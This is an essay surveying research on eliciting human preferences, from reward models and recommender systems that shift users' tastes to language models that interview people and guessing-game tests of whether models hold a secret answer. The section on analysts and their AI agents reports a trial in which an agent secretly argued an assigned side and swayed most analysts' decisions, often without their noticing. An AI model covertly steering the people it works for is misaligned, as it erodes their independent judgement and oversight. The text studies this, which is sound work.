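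Average utility is arguably the wrong standard, because it gives great weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues agree could be dangerous, and it assumes that 10 means the same to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling doesn't harm the ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, as in the simplest case of Thurstone's law. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because customers differ far more about the grant information than about the answer without it.

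Average win rates also reward dishonest answers. In the three-group example, people who want A could put it on top by claiming to prefer C to B. Only slightly more than a sixth of the largest group would need to do this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem by estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single one. They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some judgements were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. To keep the scoring models from inferring the standard from the question, they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data did so for 25% of these prompts. The better version of the new method did so for 13% when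 it judged each answer by the low end of its range, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

Without cautious scoring, the new method preferred harmful answers slightly more often than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the caution. The team relabelled the data to strengthen the effect of hidden context, so the benefit might be smaller on the original data. It tested only the scoring models, not chatbots trained with them. Caution would probably not help the low-income students either, because customers disagree most about the grant information and cautious scoring would penalise it. The developers might at least notice the disagreement from the wide range.

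## 2009–2026: recommenders that change the tastes they measure

Film, music and news services record far more choices than any experimenter could collect. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) find that most standard recommendation algorithms assume the tastes behind those choices are fixed. Matrix factorization, one of the most popular, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and estimates the missing ratings from the known ones. The table has no dates, so the method can't account for changes in a user's tastes.

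Such a record can mislead because people rate carelessly, the service influences their ratings, they act on impulses they don't endorse, and some make choices in order to influence the service.

### Ratings that differ the second time

In 2009 Xavier Amatriain and colleagues asked people to rate the same films on three occasions. A person's ratings of the same film on two of those occasions typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars on a five-star scale, depending on the pair of occasions. These figures are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large differences.

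If tastes stayed fixed and the errors were independent, each single rating would be off by that figure divided by √2, or 0.39 to 0.58 stars. Even a perfect model of everyone's tastes would miss their next ratings by that much. In the same year, a team won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, with a typical error of 0.86 stars. If Netflix's customers were about as inconsistent as Amatriain's participants, noise made up between a fifth and just under half of the winners' squared error.

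Asking again would average out errors of this kind, but not one that pushes all the answers the same way.

### Ratings that follow the display

Many services show users a predicted rating before they watch something. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) tested whether this changes the ratings people give afterwards. They showed people a rating for a television programme, supposedly from a recommender system, then asked for their own rating after they had watched it. They had set some of the displayed ratings high and others low. People's own ratings moved towards the number they had seen, though less when they had reason to doubt the system.

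The effect resembles the way social security numbers influenced the prices that students offered for keyboards, except that here the anchor is the service's own prediction. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, the service predicts four, and she moves a quarter of the way towards the prediction. She rates it 3.25, so the service records an error of 0.75 stars instead of 1 and looks more accurate because it influenced her. If it then trains on her rating, it will overestimate how much she likes similar programmes.

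A rating given after the programme doesn't show whether she enjoyed it more or only reported it differently. The difference matters because a biased report leaves her tastes unchanged, and a service could correct for the bias by collecting some ratings without showing a prediction.

### Impulse and second thoughts

Services usually rely on clicks and viewing time because few users rate anything. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled a user whose clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of what she wants. After each item, an impulsive part of her may take over and continue to the next one, whether or not it is worth her time. Otherwise, a more deliberate part decides whether it is.

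Suppose her considered part wants to stop now, and the impulsive part takes over with probability p after each post. On average she will look at p/(1 − p) more posts, which is one if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. A platform that measures viewing time would conclude that she likes the posts with p = 0.9 much more, when her considered part judges all of the extra posts a waste of time. Lankireddy and colleagues conclude that users can get minimal utility from a platform that treats their engagement as a measure of utility. In the model, her considered part also decides whether to open the app, so she may leave a platform that becomes too hard to stop using.

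Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for such a conflict on Twitter in early 2023. They showed each participant the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected for them and the latest tweets from the accounts they followed, and asked what they thought of each tweet. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

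So people's clicks differed from their stated wishes mainly on politics, and it isn't obvious that a recommender should follow the stated wishes instead. Someone may tell a researcher that she dislikes angry tweets because she thinks she ought to. The team also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted, which reduced the hostility but seemed likely to show people more tweets from their own political side.

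### Choosing in order to train the algorithm

Users who know that a service learns from their choices have a reason to choose with future recommendations in mind. Sarah Cen and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they had built. They told some listeners that its algorithm relied mostly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mostly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second.

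Nearly half of the participants said that they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. The Twenty Questions players similarly steered the program with their answers. Such behavior makes clicks less reliable as evidence of preferences. For example, a listener may skip a song she loves because her children use the same account, and a service that counts the skip as a dislike will infer the opposite of her actual preference.

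Such a listener's taste is stable, but to infer it, a service would need to model her beliefs about its algorithm. Those beliefs will change whenever the company announces a new algorithm.

### A taste that moves with each recommendation

In all these cases, the user could in principle have had the same tastes from beginning to end. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study what happens if the recommendations change the tastes themselves. They describe a person's tastes by a list of numbers, p, with one entry for each attribute of the items, and they describe each item by a similar list, q. Both lists are scaled to length 1. Her rating of the item is p·q, the sum of the products of matching entries, which runs from −1 to 1. Once she has consumed it, her new tastes are

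p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

where η is a positive number that sets how easily she is influenced. If she likes the item, her tastes move towards it. If she dislikes it, p·q is negative and they move away.

For example, suppose a viewer's tastes are 0.6 for documentaries and 0.8 for comedies, with η = 0.5. The service shows her a pure documentary, so q is (1, 0).

1. She rates it 0.6. The rule adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to her documentary entry, which gives (0.9, 0.8). Rescaling gives (0.75, 0.66), so she now prefers documentaries.
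2. She rates a second documentary 0.75. The rule gives (1.12, 0.66), which rescales to (0.86, 0.51).

Each documentary divides the ratio of her comedy entry to her documentary entry by 1 + η, which is 1.5 here. After five documentaries, she would rate the next one about 0.98. Small initial differences can also become large. If two viewers start out rating documentaries 0.1 and −0.1, their ratings after ten documentaries will be about 0.99 and −0.99.

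Dean and Morgenstern prove that under this rule a service can get high ratings just by finding one item that the viewer likes at all and showing it repeatedly. In the example, the ratings fall short of the maximum by 0.4, then 0.25, then 0.14, and the total shortfall never reaches 1, however long the service continues. High ratings are therefore not evidence that the service learned what she originally wanted.

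The service could instead try to leave her tastes where they were. If it shows her one documentary and then one comedy, the first multiplies her documentary entry by 1.5 and the second does the same to her comedy entry, so after rescaling she is back at (0.6, 0.8). Her two ratings average only 0.63, but showing her only comedies would soon bring her ratings close to 1. Dean and Morgenstern show how to find such a mix in general, if the catalogue is varied enough.

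This also makes tastes hard to measure. In that sequence the viewer rates the documentary 0.6 and the comedy 0.66. Watching the documentary lowered her interest in comedy from 0.8, so a service that assumes fixed tastes will conclude that she barely prefers comedies. A service that knew η could correct for the change, and Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the original tastes can be recovered. Nobody knows η for a real viewer, and it presumably differs between viewers and between kinds of film.

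The rule is an assumption borrowed from models of political polarisation. It leaves out boredom, although Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations. The model is best read as showing what would follow if liking something made people like similar things more. That is plausible for some music and most politics, but much less so for documentaries about the same war.

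Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a recommender that keeps learning from users but still treats their tastes as fixed, while those tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it learns their preferences anyway. How often it recommends items other than its current best guess has a large effect on where users' tastes end up, and recommenders that seldom experiment can polarise them. The thesis compares this with a 2014 study by Tien Nguyen and colleagues, who found that the films recommended to real users became less varied over time, and that users who took the recommendations enjoyed what they watched. These findings fit the model, but they would also fit a service that was gradually learning users' narrow, fixed tastes.

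### Estimating and penalising shifts

A company can't easily tell these explanations apart afterwards, and by then it has already influenced its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) therefore propose forecasting, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change people's preferences. They were mainly worried about systems trained to maximise engagement over months, which have an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

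Their method trains a neural network on past records of slates and choices. The network takes a user's history and outputs a range of likely preferences for the next moment. A choice model, which the researchers have to supply, converts those preferences into the probability of picking each item on the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match what users picked. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use it to generate a slate, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

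They then need a way to say that a forecast is bad. They choose some path of preferences that they consider safe, and compare how much the user values the items she picks under her shifted preferences with how much she would have valued the same items under the safe ones. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

D = Σ (value under shifted preferences − value under safe preferences)

If the viewer from the earlier example watches three documentaries, she values them at 0.6, 0.75 and 0.86. If the safe path is simply her starting preferences, each is worth 0.6, so D is 0 + 0.15 + 0.26 = 0.41. (It isn't a distance in the strict sense. A shift that makes her like what she picks less than before would count as negative, and could cancel out another shift.)

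Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier work in economics. The network predicted their preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rule. The recommender trained on long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender, which tried only to satisfy current preferences, did the same to a lesser degree. On the team's measure, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty.

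These figures show that the method works when people resemble the simulation. With real users, how much of a change in behaviour counts as a change in taste depends on the choice model. If someone's share of clicks on documentaries rises from 50% to 73%, a plain logistic model will estimate that her preference has grown by one unit. But if the service had moved documentaries to the top of the page, part or all of that rise could come from position bias, the tendency to pick whatever comes first. Armstrong and Mindermann's point about inferring goals from behaviour applies to every such estimate.

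The forecasts also depend on which recommenders produced the old data. Records from a service that never recommended opera can't be used to predict how its listeners would respond to a month of it. Carroll and colleagues hope that companies' records come from many different systems, which is probably true of a large platform. They acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice.

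### Earlier or later preferences

The penalty requires someone to decide which preferences are safe, which is a value judgment. Suppose a listener values an evening of pop at 6 and an evening of opera at 2. If a service plays her opera for a month, she will value opera at 9. Otherwise her tastes will stay the same. Should the service play her opera?

It should not if we judge by her earlier preferences, since 6 is more than 2. Carroll and colleagues consider this option first and call it very crude. It protects her against manipulation, but it treats every acquired taste as damage, including those she would have been glad to acquire.

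The service should play the opera if we judge by the preferences she ends up with, because 9 is more than 6. But the same numbers would also fit a gambling app that turned a reluctant customer into an enthusiastic one.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued for weighing a person's past, present and future values together. With equal weights, opera scores 5.5 and pop 6, so the service should leave her tastes alone. If her later self counts double, perhaps because it will be around for longer, opera scores 6.7 and beats pop. The answer depends on the weights, which can't be inferred from her choices.

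Carroll and colleagues prefer to estimate how a listener's tastes would have changed without the recommender, by simulating one that picks items at random. This allows for ordinary changes of taste, but random selection isn't neutral either. If nine tenths of a catalogue is pop, a listener whose tastes follow what she hears will drift towards pop, and the measure will count that drift as natural.

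Another approach considers how a preference changed. Matija Franklin and colleagues (2022), whom Lankireddy and colleagues cite, sort preference changes into types and discuss which are permissible. On such a view, the opera is acceptable if the listener asked for an introduction to it, but the gambling app is unacceptable if it exploited a weakness she was trying to control. This approach seems closest to how people judge influence by friends and teachers, but it is also the hardest to turn into a formula, because two listeners can make identical choices even if only one of them asked for the change.

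In 2024 Carroll and other colleagues compared eight formal ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve when it can influence those preferences. Each either permitted influence that people would probably not want or was so cautious that it ruled out useful help. A service can at least ask people in advance which changes they would welcome, though their answers will depend on their tastes at the time.

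### Analysts and their AI agents

Most of the evidence for shifting preferences comes from models and simulations. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a randomised trial with people, though it was about professional judgement, not taste. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, who estimate causes and effects from data, to work with an AI coding agent. The participants had to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend what to do with it.

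In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts faced four decisions during their analysis, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned a side.

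The analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The same rate would result if the coin settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts split evenly on the rest. Among analysts who had already taken a side before the agent argued for one, 60% switched when it argued for the other side, compared with 6% when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report on the trial.

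The random assignment is strong evidence that the agent caused this. An observer who fitted a ranking of statistical methods to one analyst's choices would mostly have recovered the leaning of the agent that analyst was randomly assigned. This error is easy to catch in the trial because analysts had agents with different leanings. In ordinary work, many analysts may use the same model with the same leanings, and its influence would then look like a professional consensus.

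The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. The agent's leaning on that question moved the recommendation by an estimated 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article on the trial, notes that the test was one-sided, which makes a low p-value easier to reach. The earlier decisions may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned leanings alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

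More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent had swayed these analysts about as much as the rest, according to *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian report by Obozrevatel. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

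This recalls the people who defended a choice of face that they had never made, but those people had missed a swap, while the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. An analyst who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason, wherever she first heard it, so leaving out the agent is weak evidence that she had forgotten its part. She may have found the argument convincing, in which case the decision was arguably hers. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate analysts who were persuaded by the agent from those who went along to save effort.

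KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also deliberately made the agents' leanings stronger than usual, so an ordinary agent might sway people less. They tested only one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and didn't follow the analysts afterwards to see whether they would choose the same method again when working alone. The result is therefore firm evidence that an AI agent can change what people choose, but only weak evidence that it changes what they prefer.

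One remedy Mediafax lists is to ask for the expert's opinion before the agent gives a recommendation, which would preserve a record of her initial view. If she then changed her mind, someone would still have to judge whether she had learned something or deferred to the agent.

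## 2023–2026: language models that ask people what they want

PicHunter failed a user who was looking for a flamingo because none of its 18 measurements captured curves. Most early programs had the same weakness, since someone had to decide beforehand which attributes mattered. A language model can ask about anything people have words for, and it can use an untidy answer such as "I avoid politics, but now and then I like a political article." It also starts with some information about what people tend to like, so it might predict that a marathon runner would read about knee injuries even if she hasn't mentioned her knees.

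Language models have turned out to be less good at choosing a series of questions and keeping track of the answers, so several of the systems below use the older formulas for part of this work.

### Five-minute interviews

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. Each of the 388 participants considered one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some people to judge examples it had invented, others to answer yes-or-no questions, and others to answer open-ended questions. A comparison group instead wrote a short paragraph about their preferences.

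The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer. When the score also rewarded speed, the interviews beat the paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every topic, though the difference on the loaf-of-bread question could have been due to chance.

For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse after reading the paragraphs than with no information. This may be noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and then accepted one ending in .edu. That fits Slovic's view that people work out some preferences only when they consider a specific case.

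Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed what people wanted. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and found no effect. This is decent evidence against a large shift in one direction. But shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, and writing a paragraph may itself shape a preference. GPT-4 also only asked questions, whereas the agents that swayed Anthropic's analysts argued for a side.

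### OPEN

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) reports that ordinary language models learn little about a user from a few questions, but are decent at proposing questions and judging how likely each answer is. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that divides the work between the language model and probabilistic reasoning differently and can be used to learn people's preferences for news articles.

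1. GPT-4 names ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. A Bayesian procedure draws many possible sets of weights for those features. The weights vary more for features that GPT-4 ranked highly.
3. The procedure considers imaginary articles with two features each. Ten features give 45 such articles and 990 pairs of them, and it picks the pair whose comparison should give the most information about the weights.
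4. GPT-4 puts the comparison into ordinary words and writes an example for each side.
5. The reader chooses, and the procedure revises the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, taking an article's score to be the sum of its features' weights.

The weights matter because a ranking of the features often isn't enough to predict which of two articles a reader will choose. Suppose a reader ranks science first, then food, sport and politics. If her weights are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, an article on the science of politics and one on food at sports grounds both score 0.5, and she is equally likely to choose either. If her weight for science is 2 instead, her ranking is the same, but she will choose the article on the science of politics 73% of the time. Handa and colleagues found that people's own rankings of the features predicted their choices poorly, and that OPEN also did worse when it used only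 the order of its weights.

They tested six combinations of questioner and predictor, with 39 to 48 people for each. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN improved its predictions most over the five minutes, and the other combinations help to explain why:

- When GPT-4 made the predictions from answers to OPEN's questions, it did worse than the Bayesian procedure, so it was making poor use of the answers.
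- When GPT-4 chose the comparisons and the Bayesian procedure made the predictions, the results were also worse, so GPT-4 was choosing less useful questions.
- When people had to read the comparisons as bare lists of features, they became much worse at expressing their preferences. One wrote of being "thoroughly confused".

When GPT-4 also made the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than its comparison questions, though not as well as the full system. OPEN can't use open-ended answers, so it doesn't use all of a language model's strengths. However, some users disliked the open-ended questions, and one complained that the chatbot behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

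This was a small test. With 15 pairs, one person's accuracy has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Averaging over 40 people reduces that error considerably, but everyone judged the same 30 articles, so another set of articles might have given a different gap.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

In 2025 Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to train language models to update their beliefs properly. In their task, a simulated user repeatedly picks a flight from a small set, and the model has to recommend the one she will want next. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a follow-up with the same task and models, describes each flight by its departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user has a hidden weight for each. Qiu and colleagues trained language models to give the same recommendations as a Bayesian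 assistant, which keeps a probability for every possible set of weights.

Even the Bayesian assistant's mistakes are useful in training, because every recommendation follows from what the model has also seen. The model could instead be trained on perfect recommendations from a teacher who already knows the user's weights. Suppose 70% of travellers care mostly about price and 30% mostly about time. Before the first choice, the perfect teacher recommends the fast flight to the second group, although nothing in the conversation shows what they prefer. The Bayesian assistant recommends the cheap flight to everyone and is wrong 30% of the time. If a traveller then picks the fast flight, and people choose the flight that doesn't match their priority 10% of the time, the probability that she cares mostly about time rises from 30% to 79%, and the assistant switches to recommending the fast flight.

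Qiu and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The follow-up compares a model trained with Bayesian teaching to one trained on perfect recommendations. Its title suggests that the trained models are still limited more by their beliefs about the user than by how they act on those beliefs. Both projects keep the user's preference weights fixed.

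### BED-LLM step by step

OPEN needs a list of features, and the flight task has only four. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to search for anything a language model can describe, such as a celebrity or a paragraph about someone's taste in films. In a game of Twenty Questions, the method takes five steps each turn.

1. The model proposes a varied batch of possible targets. It then checks each against every earlier answer and throws out those that conflict. The survivors all get the same probability.
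2. The model writes several candidate questions.
3. For each question and each surviving target, the model estimates the probability of each answer. The program uses these estimates to calculate the question's expected information gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the answer to the record and starts again.

The calculation in the third step is

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the target were known

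Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a search for a man born in the 20th century. The figures are in bits.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty given the target | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Several earlier methods assumed that the target determines every answer, so they used only the first column of figures. They would rate the question about heavy metal almost as highly as the one about Europe, although someone who knew that the target was Barack Obama still couldn't answer the heavy metal question. With films, such a method might select a question about a viewer's favourite flavour of ice cream, which is hard to predict but unrelated to their taste in films.

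Choudhury and colleagues had six language models ask questions to identify 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things, with a second copy of the model or a different model answering. BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over telling a model to ask good questions. The success rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 45% to 93% for animals and from 34% to 64% for things. Much of the improvement came from checking proposed targets against earlier answers. Without this check, GPT-4o identified only 25% of the animals, because the targets it proposed often contradicted those answers.

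For films, the program asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films. The gain over plain prompting was smaller, and there was no gain when the program used only the first column's measure. The 200 "users" were language models playing written profiles, and they also rated the recommendations. Li and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could imitate people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions, so this kind of test may also work for films. But the preferences in a written profile never change, and a real viewer might answer a question carelessly. The check that helped so much with animals could then rule out her actual taste, as happened with the laptop buyer.

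BED-LLM is also slow, because it has to estimate many answers before asking each question. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, moved this computation into training. They rewarded a model for asking questions with a high information gain, which they calculated from a fixed list of targets and a larger model's judgements. The trained model then asked good questions without calculating information gain, and did better than methods that do, with much less computation. Training on Twenty Questions also improved its performance on Medi-Q, a test in which a model questions a patient before answering a medical question.

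### What models fail to ask

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, draw out preferences without such help. GPT-4o played a user who had up to three hidden preferences and answered truthfully but volunteered little. A model succeeded if its final answer or summary satisfied all of the user's preferences.

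Across all the tasks, which again included Twenty Questions, success ranged from 32% to 98%. With three hidden preferences, every model succeeded about 90% of the time when the topic was medical care, but only 20% to 50% when it was shopping. In one example, a user who avoided spicy food was looking for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, asked first about cuisine, then about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and festivals, and asked about diet only in its fifth question.

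The most common errors came after a model had learned a preference, when it contradicted the preference later in the conversation or followed it only in part. Success rates rose sharply when the simulated user could comment on a draft. For patent summaries, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 64% to 100%. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider users this active unrealistic, but a service could encourage people to comment by showing them a draft early.

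A model can guess the right answer without asking good questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, found that a mid-sized model got 60–70% of Medi-Q cases right before asking anything. They therefore built 5,251 problems, most with a definite set of missing facts, and recorded whether a model had obtained enough of those facts to determine the answer. For example, if a model knows that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, it may have to ask about gills, eggs and feathers to be sure which one it is.

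The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the right number hardly improved their choice of questions, and they often stopped asking too early. A poor first question mattered little if the model kept asking. The problem is probably worse for tastes, since nobody can say how many facts about a person would be enough.

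### Asking the model instead of the person

All these systems question a real or simulated user. With some newer ones, the user instead describes what she wants in a few sentences, and the program prompts a language model to estimate how much she would pay for a given flight or apartment. The program then fits a utility function to these estimates and acts on it. The estimates are of the user's preferences, not any the model itself may have.

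Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any single utility function could reproduce such replies. They asked for the most that the person would pay for an item. They also named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make her indifferent between them. If an offer's value to her is the item's utility in dollars minus its price, the two kinds of answer must be consistent.

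Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a nonstop flight and $300 for one with a stop. The flights cost $350 and $280, so the first leaves her $50 better off and the second $20. The second should therefore have to be $30 cheaper for her to be indifferent between them. If the model's answer to a direct question about this difference is $60, no utilities fit all three answers. If its answer is instead that the second flight would have to cost $10 more, that implies she prefers the second flight, so an agent would buy a different ticket depending on which question its programmer chose.

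Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels to each of six models, 15 times each, using nine descriptions of what a person wanted. They gave each item whatever utility best fitted the answers. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no utility function fitted the average answers for any of the nine descriptions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the test ruled out a utility function for four of the nine.

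The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels, but the hotel questions had a different structure, so the comparison is loose. Qwen had the largest error on hotels despite failing the fewest tests, probably because its answers varied so much that the tests couldn't separate contradictions from noise. The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42–88% of direct comparisons, depending on the model. In one to six comparisons out of 48, they clearly favoured opposite offers.

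Repeating the questions doesn't remove the disagreement between answers to the two kinds of question. People are inconsistent in much the same way, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found when they compared prices with choices. Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so the models may be no less consistent than the people they stand in for. But an agent that uses these estimates to spend someone's money may make a choice that depends on a programmer's wording, and the person whose money it spends would have no way of knowing. Ford and colleagues recommend running the same test before relying on a model, and checking its judgements against real people's where possible.

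Methods that fit utilities to the person's own answers avoid this problem. In OPEN, GPT-4 names the features, words the questions and decides which features an article has, but the weights come from the reader's choices. BED-LLM avoids the problem only partly, because the person answers the questions but the model judges which tastes her answers fit. Inconsistencies in people's answers still affect both methods. Asking only one kind of question would hide the contradictions without removing them.

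## 2023–2026: whether a language model holds one answer in mind during a guessing game

Language models can also play guessing games in which they are supposed to have a secret word and a person asks questions to find it. A secret word is about the simplest stable target possible, because it only has to stay the same until the game ends and requires no tastes or utilities. But a model can answer convincingly for a whole game without having a secret word.

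### Regenerating the last reply

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a person who asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of Twenty Questions. They argue that the chatbot makes up each answer when the question comes, to fit its earlier answers, instead of picking an object and sticking to it as a person would. At any point many objects may fit, and each new answer rules some out.

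The test needs only a button that regenerates the last reply. Suppose the person gives up and asks what the object is, and the chatbot names a violin. The person presses the button, and the chatbot names a guitar, which also fits every earlier answer. The chatbot probably did not have the violin in mind all along.

A language model takes in the conversation so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers a model that has to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". The text is identical in every run up to that point, so the model's internal state is identical too. If it later names 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference must have arisen after "DONE".

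The argument does not rule out a model that chooses the same number, such as 7, whenever it gets that instruction. Regenerating its reply would then keep producing 7, but this would also happen if the model chose no number beforehand and only favoured 7 once someone asked.

### Ten numbers in separate runs

Another test avoids asking for the secret. The experimenter tells a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asks in separate runs whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model picks a number before it gets the question and answers honestly, it accepts a guess only in the runs where it picked that number. So

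Σ P(yes to i) = Σ P(the number is i) = 1

The model doesn't have to pick each number equally often. If it picks 7 in 60% of runs and 3 in the rest, the "yes" rates are 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 3 and zero for the others.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran this test on 17 models and asked each question 200 times. For 11 of the models, the rates of "yes" answers added up to less than 0.05, so these models rejected nearly every guess. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were estimating how likely a guess was to be right. Only one guess in ten is right, so "no" is the safer answer to each question, though it can't be right for all ten.

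The sum was close to one for three models: 0.98 for the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, 1.195 for the largest, and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The standard error of GPT-4o's sum is about 0.06, so on this result alone it could have been picking a number. But its sum changed a lot when Huang and colleagues changed the range.

| Numbers to choose from | Sum of "yes" rates |
|---|---|
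| 1–2 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 2.18 |
| 1–5 | 1.6 |
| 1–7 | 0.92 |
| 1–10 | 1.085 |
| 1–20 | 0.08 |
| 1–40 | 0.005 |

A model that had picked one number from 1 to 3 could not accept more than two of the three on average. If 1 and 2 were the only options, a model that answered honestly could not reject both every time.

Even a sum of exactly one for every range would not have proved that the model had a number in mind, because a model that never picks a number but accepts each of ten guesses with a 10% chance would also score one. If the model is honest, the test can only show that it didn't pick a number.

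Some of the 17 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these also did poorly. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.205. However, the message confirming that the model had thought of a number used the same fixed wording in every run, so these models apparently had no chance to write a number down until after they received the guess.

In *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, Hoza (2025) found that both the prompt and the choice of model significantly affected how well models did.

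### Drift, or nothing to drift

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked which item a model said it had chosen over the course of individual games. The model secretly chose one item from a list of ten numbers or ten named things, then answered yes-or-no questions from a second model. After each answer, the team copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that the question didn't affect the original game.

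The selected item changed at least once in 94–100% of games, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, it changed on 43% of turns when the items were numbers and on 23% when they were named things. But another model checked the games for contradictions and found none in GPT-4o's answers. Versions that reasoned before answering did not reliably change items less often. For DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning raised the rate of change from 38% to 54% with numbers and lowered it from 38% to 27% with named things.

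Luo and colleagues interpret this as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov objects that the question about the selected item is itself new text, and that the answer shows only what the model favours after processing it. On this view, the model had not formed a belief that could drift.

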